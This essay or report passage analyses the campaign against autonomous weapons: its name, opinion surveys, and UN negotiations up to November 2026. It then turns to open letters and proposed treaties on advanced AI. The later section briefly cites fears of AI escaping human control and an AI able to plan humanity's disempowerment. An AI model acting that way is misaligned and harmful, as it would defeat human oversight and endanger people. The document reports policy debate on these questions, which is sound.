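It is hard to say how much coverage the name brought the campaign. Carpenter thought it affected coverage, but journalists had been writing about robot soldiers with the same film references for about six years before the campaign launched. Separating the name's effect from this existing interest would require comparing similar campaigns with and without a striking name. Perhaps the name mainly helped by linking the campaign to stories newspapers would have run anyway, so that reporters writing about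 military robots had someone to call.

Critics said the name drew attention but hurt the campaign's credibility. Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify complicated questions. A reader of Carpenter's blog worried instead that comic-book language would make a serious subject easy to laugh at. The name is also a poor description of the campaign's subject, since real autonomous weapons are mostly drones, missiles and guns on ships. It leaves out most military AI, including software that recommends targets for a person to approve, so an army could rely heavily on such software and truthfully say that it has no killer robots.

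### Does the name frighten people?

Carpenter tested McNeal's accusation in 2013 with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on Duck of Minerva. She asked half of them about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". In a later question, half read about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and half about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording made almost no difference to either answer. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and most supported a campaign against them.

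With about 500 people in each group, the survey could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Respondents also read the phrase only once, just after reading a description of the weapon. Years of headlines might have a larger effect, and the name may matter most to people who never read a description. But the result is strong evidence against the claim that public opposition is simply a reaction to a frightening label.

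The same survey asked about films such as *The Terminator*, and half the respondents got this question before the one about weapons. Carpenter reported in 2014 that neither having seen the film nor being reminded of it had a significant effect. In 2018 she and Kevin Young published a fuller analysis, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*. They found more opposition among people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines, and a reminder of the films strengthened this link among the keenest viewers. However, people who already distrusted robots may have chosen to watch more of these films.

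### When opposition weakens

The campaign has often cited Ipsos polls. In December 2018, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries said they opposed the weapons. In a later poll, 66 per cent of opponents said letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line" and 53 per cent said the weapons would be unaccountable.

These polls asked about the weapons without giving any circumstances. The political scientist Michael Horowitz supplied some in two survey experiments. Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports his finding that people were also more supportive when asked about costs and benefits than when asked about morals. This framing effect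 is more useful to governments that want the weapons than to the campaign.

Carpenter disputed Horowitz's approach in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), and Horowitz replied a week later in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Their disagreement matters because the Martens Clause refers to "public conscience" without defining it. If the phrase means what people think is right, a scenario that offers them a military advantage measures how easily they can be tempted. If it means what they would accept in a war, they need to know what they would give up under a ban. Politically, Horowitz's results are the more worrying for campaigners, since a government that wanted these weapons would certainly mention the enemy's weapons.

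*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports the most informative experiment. In June 2022 the researchers asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group. In the scenario, a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone that a pilot controls or one that chooses its own target. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups and gave each group different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

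With no information about risk, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Applying the study's odds ratios to that figure gives rough percentages for three of the other groups:

| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 per cent |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13 per cent |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | About 61 per cent |
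| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 66 per cent |

A modest accuracy advantage for the autonomous drone was therefore enough to turn overwhelming opposition into majority support. A larger advantage added little, and about a third of people still refused the autonomous drone. Some of the initial opposition came from assumptions about accuracy. Rosendorf and colleagues asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risks, and these respondents put the chance of misidentifying a target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Even those who thought the risks were equal tended to prefer the piloted drone.

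The fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths. They were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they chose. The lack of accountability is one of the campaign's main legal arguments, and people seem to agree with it without giving it much weight.

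The results on dignity were mixed. A month after the main experiment, the researchers questioned 836 of the same people again and found that those who cared more about dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone. Yet many of them seemed willing to set this concern aside when that drone was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the two kinds of drone, but 41 per cent thought killing by computer program was less ethical. Many people apparently have a moral objection they would not describe in terms of dignity. The survey did not test the campaign's own phrase, "digital dehumanisation".

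Gubrud had warned that a case based on civilian casualties would fail if robots became more accurate than soldiers. The experiment supports him, at least on public opinion. But the argument he preferred also has limited appeal, at least when people have to weigh it against saving civilians. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend using both arguments, because fear of accidents persuades more people now and the moral objection would still apply if the machines improved.

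The researchers supplied the accuracy figures in the experiment, and participants had no reason to doubt them. In a real debate, campaigners would challenge an army's figures, as they did with the failure rates of Israeli bomblets. People also give different reasons depending on what they are asked. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, which asked about the weapons in general, most opponents cited moral principles such as the need for human judgement. When Rosendorf and colleagues described a particular strike and gave no risk figures, most of those who chose the piloted drone worried about mistakes. According to Good Authority, supporters in 2013 mostly wanted to save American lives, and hardly any suggested that robots might commit fewer war crimes. Few supporters had thought for themselves of the argument that worked so well in 2022.

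Newer evidence suggests the pattern is not limited to Americans. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

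### Did the name put governments off?

Researchers have tested how the public reacts to the name but have not tested diplomats in the same way. The evidence on diplomats comes from interviews and from people who sat in the meetings, and Carpenter used both for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). At the UN meeting in May 2014, she heard no campaigner mention Robocop or the Terminator from the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction were opponents of a ban trying to portray the campaign as hysterical. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could behave better than soldiers, accused campaigners of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, a legal expert, began his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective".

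Solovyeva and Hynek argue that such reactions are part of a larger failure, which they call over-securitisation. To securitise an issue is to present it as a threat so grave that it justifies emergency measures. They think campaigners overdid this. As scientists, companies, officials and governments joined in, each described the danger differently and the message lost its focus. Campaigners also tied the issue to too many other things, including landmines, weapons of mass destruction and *The Terminator*. This created a strong stigma around a vague target, which made it easier for opponents to dismiss the whole idea. Solovyeva and Hynek do not oppose a ban, but they recommend a calmer debate among experts that aims for the minimum everyone can accept.

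Their best evidence is a definition Russia proposed in 2018, which limited fully autonomous weapons to those that work "without any participation of an operator". Hardly any real weapon fits that description, so Russia would have given up nothing under a ban that used it. The definition resembled the campaign's own early language about weapons without human supervision, and the popular image of a robot that acts entirely on its own.

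But governments have written narrow definitions for weapons with much duller names too, including blinding lasers and landmines. Russia would probably have looked for a loophole whatever the campaign was called. The campaign has used a more careful definition since at least 2021, but the deadlock has continued.

Solovyeva and Hynek point out that stigma produced treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers in much less than a decade. For landmines and cluster munitions, this happened only after supporters left the CCW, where the talks on autonomous weapons have stayed. A sober name does not help much there either, since efforts to revise the rules on "incendiary weapons" have stalled. The "lowest common denominator" approach has a poor record, as CCW members could not agree even on a weak protocol on cluster munitions.

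By March 2019, 28 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so the name had not stopped them from taking the issue seriously. According to Hunt's kit, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States were among the states that rejected proposals for a treaty, and these states were investing heavily in such weapons. That investment gave them reason enough to refuse, whatever the campaign called the weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek analysed a selection of public statements, which can show that a campaign contradicted itself but not that this changed a government's vote.

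Their argument about the weapon is more convincing than their argument about the name. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers said that a killer robot might have hunted down a person for the first time. The manufacturer replied that a person always approves an attack. A doctor treating a landmine victim knows what caused the injury, but investigators who find a drone's wreckage usually cannot tell whether a person or a computer chose the target.

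## Autonomous weapons at the UN: thirteen years without a treaty

In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold talks about autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue them. They have settled on some general principles and a rough description of the weapons, but have never agreed to negotiate a treaty.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

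The first talks were informal meetings of about a week each year from 2014 to 2016, where diplomats heard from engineers, lawyers and officers but had no power to decide anything. A review conference in December 2016 then created a Group of Governmental Experts. Any member could attend, and despite the group's name, most participants were diplomats.

In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles, affirming that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. One principle was that the machines should not be described in human terms. Every government could accept the list because it prohibited nothing. Supporters of a treaty saw it as a starting point, while opponents could cite it as evidence that existing law was enough.

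Many members wanted to start negotiations at the next review conference, in December 2021. Russia, India, the United States and others resisted, and the conference gave the experts only another ten days of meetings in 2022.

Supporters then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In July 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. He wanted it to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, and to regulate the rest. Austria introduced the first resolution on the subject that autumn, and states have voted on one every year since. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament.

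| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the first two resolutions and, after President Trump returned to office, against the next two. Overall support hardly changed, although the wording became more demanding. In 2023 states mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. By October 2026 they were calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Voting yes still committed governments to little, because an "instrument" can be a set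 of voluntary guidelines.

In Geneva, meanwhile, the CCW's members had told the experts in 2023 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and the Dutch chair circulated successive drafts. The campaign's monitoring arm counted 76 states willing to negotiate on this basis, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). But these states had endorsed versions from before the last round of changes. In the final session, which ended in early September 2026, the United States and Russia pared back the text, and Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result heavily watered down.

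The fullest summary of the September text is in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The experts described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapon and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. They excluded cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. As precautions, they said armies should use the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. Armies should also guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much.

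The Red Cross complained that the experts had mostly restated general law without agreeing on any specific prohibition. It said a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was not in the final text.

### What the main governments want

The United States wants voluntary rules. In a working paper dated 4 November 2026, it argued that governments could revise such rules as technology changed and apply them without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The Pentagon's policy, which dates from 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

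Russia says existing law already covers the weapons. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called developing restrictions or bans "premature", according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Russia has also argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

China has sounded more favourable to a ban than it probably is. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. It also defined them narrowly, to include only weapons that could not be stopped once started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would have given up very little. It abstained in the October 2026 vote.

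India has called a binding treaty premature and insists that any talks take place in the CCW, where the military powers take part. It voted against the Assembly's first resolution in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. Israel, which exports weapons with autonomous functions, thinks existing law is enough and argues that greater precision could spare civilians.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty in 2026. None of them is a major military power, but Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army, has wanted a ban since 2013. Its reasons may be military as well as humanitarian, because an arms race in autonomous weapons would favour its richer rival, India.

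The Red Cross campaigned against blinding lasers from early on, but it did not call for specific prohibitions on autonomous weapons until May 2021. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to limit where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest.

### The November 2026 review conference

There were three rival plans before the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The seven pro-treaty states wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable. The United States wanted a five-year mandate, with a report to the next review conference in 2031.

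| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven pro-treaty states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The first dispute was over speaking rights for observer organisations. Russia wanted to confine them to a slot at the end of each day, and to end the slot if any member complained that they were being political. Its target was the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two smaller CCW meetings had collapsed over this the week before. The United States also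 objected to the Russian conditions, so the two main opponents of a treaty were not working together on everything.

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026), and delegates continued informally. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, other delegations had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all its operative parts. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. According to Løvold, treaty supporters then gave way step by step through the night, offering first an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still provided for states to "negotiate"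 and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept any negotiations.

Under the final mandate, the experts will draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes slightly beyond the previous mandate, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that oversees the laws of war, regretted that members had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, but the step was small because the United States and Russia can each still block a binding result in 2028.

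### How many states support a treaty?

The campaign's most quoted figure from the conference is 98 states. Stop Killer Robots describes all of them as supporters in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news service, describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being *open to* negotiating one. Jurist's wording is safer, because a state that is open to talks may have little commitment to a treaty.

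Support shrinks as the proposal becomes more specific. In October 163 states voted for negotiations on some kind of instrument. The campaign's monitors list 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument. Only 76 had accepted the draft text as a basis for talks, and about a dozen backed the one-year deadline. These counts are not strictly comparable because they come from different dates and groups of states, but they suggest that many governments would like a treaty and see little urgency in getting one.

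### A function rather than a weapon

Many kinds of weapon can operate autonomously. A software update could let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets without changing how the drone looks. A treaty can't sensibly require members to destroy every drone that might later be made autonomous, the way it can require them to destroy every landmine. Inspectors would also find it very hard to check compliance.

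This makes a treaty harder to write, but it doesn't explain why governments have refused to start writing one. The experts, including those from the United States and Russia, agreed on a working description in September 2026. Negotiators could also start with a broad definition and argue about exceptions later, as negotiators on cluster munitions did. Agreement was easier in September, though, because nothing yet depended on the description. Governments would argue much harder over the wording if it determined which weapons became illegal.

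### No wound of its own

Unlike a blinding laser, an autonomous drone doesn't cause a distinctive kind of injury. Its explosives kill people the same way a piloted drone's do, so the rule against unnecessary suffering gives little support for a ban.

The lack of a characteristic injury seems to have made it harder to put pressure on opponents than to win support. Well over 150 governments have voted for action without seeing such an injury. But Russia and the United States have not faced evidence like the counts of duds in Lebanon that put Britain on the defensive over cluster munitions.

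### What autonomy is worth in a war

The war in Ukraine has shown why armies want autonomous weapons. Both sides jam radio signals, and a piloted drone that loses its link will often miss. Engineers on both sides have built drones that lock on to a target the pilot has picked and steer themselves for the last stretch. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Estimates like this rely heavily on people who build or buy the drones, and may be too high. But an army at war would find it hard to give up even half that improvement.

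Most of these drones might not count as autonomous weapons under the September description, because a person has chosen the specific target and the moment to attack. A treaty could exempt them and still ban drones sent to hunt for anyone in an area. But the same camera and software help with both uses, and jamming gives armies a reason to move from the first to the second.

Outside Ukraine, the best-known recent case involves software that recommends targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds approving a strike. The Israeli army said its analysts checked targets independently. Because a person approved each strike, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender.

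Military value fits the pattern of opposition fairly well. The United States, Russia and Israel all have advanced programmes and voted no in 2026. Ukraine and Poland abstained in 2024, and Poland has since left the landmine ban, which suggests that fear of invasion makes a government wary of new limits on weapons. But military value can't explain why the United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025, because autonomy was already useful in 2024. The change of president is a much better explanation, so the American position could change again.

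### The veto

The night of 20 November is the best evidence that consensus matters. A majority backed a plan to negotiate, but one delegation defeated it by refusing to accept a verb. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has drifted "from an aspiration to a requirement", which gives disproportionate leverage to any state willing to withhold its agreement.

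The veto explains only why there is no treaty in the CCW. States can negotiate elsewhere without Russia's permission, and supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans left within months of failing in Geneva. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons stayed in the CCW for another five years after the 2021 conference failed. A full explanation has to account for this choice as well as Russia's conduct.

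### Rosert and Sauer's advice

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer recognized much of this early, in *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots*, first published online in 2020. They compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and argued that it had copied a model that did not suit its target. Autonomy is harder to picture and define than a mine, and armies expect more from it. Like Gubrud, they thought the argument about civilian casualties might fail as the technology improved. Their criticism was friendly, since both wanted regulation and Sauer had worked with the roboticists' committee that first raised the issue. They suggested three changes.

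The first was to argue from human dignity instead of civilian casualties. Campaigners have largely done this by talking about "digital dehumanisation", and the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people fits the same reasoning. But the argument has not persuaded the main opponents, who can still reply that more accurate machines would spare civilians. The September text did not include the proposed ban.

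Rosert and Sauer also recommended a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They judged the diplomacy well, since most supporters now want to prohibit some uses and regulate others, and even the September text has provisions on human command. But "responsible human command" is a weak requirement, because an officer can command a unit without judging any particular attack.

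Their third suggestion was to challenge decision-making by consensus, but nobody has yet tried Rosert's proposal for two-thirds voting. In November 2026 supporters kept making concessions to Russia instead of forcing a vote. The conference had adopted no rules of procedure, so they would first have had to argue about which rules applied, and a vote might also have driven members away from the convention. Governments have adopted versions of the other two suggestions and still have no treaty.

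### Why supporters have not left

Much of the support is for negotiating inside the CCW. Brazil's joint statement in September 2026, which 47 countries supported, called the draft a basis for "negotiations within the CCW". The October resolution was also addressed to the CCW. In late September, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York were still asking for talks to begin there, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). The 163 votes therefore don't show that 163 governments are ready to negotiate outside the CCW.

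Japan's reasons are typical of governments that worry about hostile neighbours. In 2024 it told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement. But it wanted "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones, and thought states with advanced technology had to take part. A treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan but not the weapons it fears. Some NATO members have the same worry about Russia.

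No government has taken the risk of launching negotiations, as Canada did on landmines and Norway did on cluster munitions. Austria hosted a large conference in Vienna in April 2024 but did not use it to launch them. Some of the governments counted in the totals may also not be deeply committed. At the March 2026 session, only 49 countries spoke, individually or in a group. Of the 26 that spoke most, 13 supported a binding instrument and 8 did not.

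Members have also had a reason to stay in the CCW because each new mandate is a little better than the last. In October the campaign urged states to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". States accepted one anyway, presumably because refusing would have left them with no talks at all. Treaty supporters now face the same choice until 2028.

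### Where else could they go?

| Forum | Who takes part | Can one state block a text? | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Its 128 members | Yes, in practice | Ban on blinding lasers |
| General Assembly | All UN members | No | Nuclear ban, Arms Trade Treaty |
| Stand-alone process | States that accept the aim | No, if they allow voting | Bans on landmines and cluster munitions |

The case for a stand-alone process is that it would produce a treaty, probably with real prohibitions. Participating states could ban weapons that target people and set out in detail what human control requires. In November 2026, Grete Herlofson, who leads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modeled on the landmine and cluster munition talks. She said she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW. Arms companies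 that sell to many countries might also avoid products that a large group of buyers had outlawed.

Sceptics can reply that the model worked best when several governments that had the weapon were ready to give it up, as Britain and France eventually were. If few states with serious autonomous weapons joined, the treaty would look more like the nuclear ban. It might also be harder to enforce through stigma, because campaigners can photograph a bomblet in a field but can't photograph the software that makes a weapon autonomous. If NATO members did join, they would have to decide how far they could fight alongside American forces that used autonomous weapons, which was already a difficult question with cluster munitions.

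Negotiating in the General Assembly would be a compromise. Every UN member could take part, including the 65 or so outside the CCW, and opponents could argue their case but not block the talks. Opponents could still boycott the talks, as the nuclear powers did in 2017.

Supporters could also stay in Geneva until there is a text and then take it to New York. Governments took the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, to the General Assembly after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a UN conference that worked by consensus. The Assembly adopted the same text a few days later by 154 votes to 3. But the United States had helped to write that treaty and voted for it, and the three states that blocked it were fairly isolated. An autonomous weapons text would first have to be acceptable to both the United States and Russia in the expert group, so it might contain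 little worth adopting by the time it reached New York.

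## Campaigns for a treaty on advanced AI

The campaign against autonomous weapons has a coalition of charities, a draft text and a place on the UN's agenda. People who want a treaty on advanced AI have so far relied mostly on open letters. The four appeals since 2023 that have drawn the most attention each used a different label.

### Four appeals

AI researchers had signed such letters before. Belfield records that after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, more than 8,000 people signed one calling for safe and beneficial AI. They asked mainly for research, which didn't require anyone to give anything up.

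In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the scientists' letters on autonomous weapons, went further in a new letter by asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No leading laboratory paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

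Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and called reducing it "a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, although the pause letter had been aimed at companies like theirs. The statement was easy to sign because it contained no explanation of how AI might cause extinction and no demand for specific action.

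Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. The statement may have helped, though the sudden popularity of ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention. The interest did not last. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that within two years the British and American institutes had been renamed and the summit's theme had become "AI Action". Many attendees thought it resembled a trade show.

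The third appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, appeared in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run it. They warn of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, the manipulation of children, unemployment and the loss of human control, among other dangers. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do or be used for.

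More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The campaign has more Chinese support than most Western campaigns, with signatures from the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai.

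Over the next six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than twenty countries. They hoped that by the end of 2026 governments would either start work on a General Assembly resolution or announce treaty negotiations. With a few weeks of the year left, governments had not agreed on any red lines. The organisers' website lists the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, among leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails", which is hard to reconcile with his government's position at the UN.

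The Future of Life Institute launched the fourth appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Its preamble lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction.

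The statement has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize, also signed. The signatories did not all describe their demand in the same way. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell saying that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

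This appeal's clearest effect has been on legislators. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented an American bill with the same aim (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The statement may not have prompted either bill, since lawmakers had also watched a summer of incidents with AI agents, but both bills used its term, "superintelligence".

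### What each label would prohibit

| Label | What it would prohibit | How easily negotiators could define it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training anything more powerful than a named model, for a fixed time | Fairly easily, if companies disclose how much computing power they use |
| Extinction risk | Nothing by itself | Hardly, because it names an outcome and experts disagree about what could cause it |
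| Red lines | Particular uses and abilities | Easily for some, barely at all for others |
| Superintelligence | Building AI that outperforms people at nearly everything | Hard to test, because the aim is to stop it before anyone has built it |

A pause is the most concrete of these, but its terms go out of date. The pause proposed in March 2023 applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, then the most powerful available, and within two years many companies had passed that threshold. The six-month limit also makes the demand look modest but leaves open what happens afterwards.

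"Extinction risk" is a reason to act that could support almost any policy. That helped the 2023 statement attract people who disagreed about much else. It also let a company sign the statement and keep building larger models without contradicting itself.

"Red lines" refers to a list that nobody has written yet. The organisers offer examples but endorse none, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. One example would forbid governments from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A government can make that promise without measuring what any model can do, and the American and Chinese presidents made a similar one in 2024. Another would forbid using AI systems whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" to manipulate large populations. To apply that rule, inspectors would need an agreed test of persuasion and a way to tell manipulation from advertising.

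A list lets governments accept some items and refuse others. The organisers present this as a strength and call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". The danger is that governments will agree only on things they never meant to do. The organisers' examples of red lines include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, on which the Geneva talks have produced no treaty.

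### What counts as superintelligence?

One advantage of "superintelligence" as a campaign label is that AI companies chose the word themselves. Several say openly that they want to build superintelligence, so critics cannot easily accuse campaigners of inventing the target. But people use the word to mean very different things.

The Sanders–Casar bill shows how much depends on the wording of a definition. Its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system has to meet only one of them. The table compares both with the Future of Life Institute's wording.

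| Source | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's statement | AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| Hardin's press release for the same statement | AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks |
| Sanders and Casar, first definition | AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so |
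| Sanders and Casar, second definition | AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity |

Under the first of these wordings, a system that beat everyone at all but a handful of mental tasks might still be legal, and a company could leave a weakness in its model to keep it legal. Manufacturers found a similar way round the ban on blinding lasers by calling their products dazzlers. Under the bill's first definition, by contrast, a court might find that today's strongest models are already superintelligent, because they match skilled people at a broad range of tasks. The bill would then shut down existing products, and the new federal agency it creates would have to supervise their destruction. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

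The second definition comes closest to what most campaigners fear, but it is the hardest to test, because a direct test of whether a system can overthrow a government would be unsafe.

President Trump complicated matters further in September 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their documents. He explained, "It's not artificial, it's super", though he added that it might sometimes be "too super". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, the order binds only the agencies, though Trump also said that anyone who kept using the old term was "the enemy". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still using the old term in December.

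There is no sign that he did this to frustrate the campaign, but it could have that effect. Campaigners use the word to separate a hypothetical machine they want to ban from ordinary AI they want to keep. If officials use it for every chatbot, a call to ban superintelligence sounds like a call to ban AI. Armies and manufacturers have often given their weapons milder names to avoid a ban, whereas in this case a government applied the campaigners' own word to AI in general.

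### From a label to a limit on chips

A treaty can avoid defining superintelligence by restricting what developers need to build it. The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes the draft and presents it as one way to carry out the October 2025 statement.

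Developers train a model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. More operations generally produce a more capable model, and an inspector can estimate the number of operations from the chips used and how long they ran. The draft therefore sets its limits by number of operations.

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
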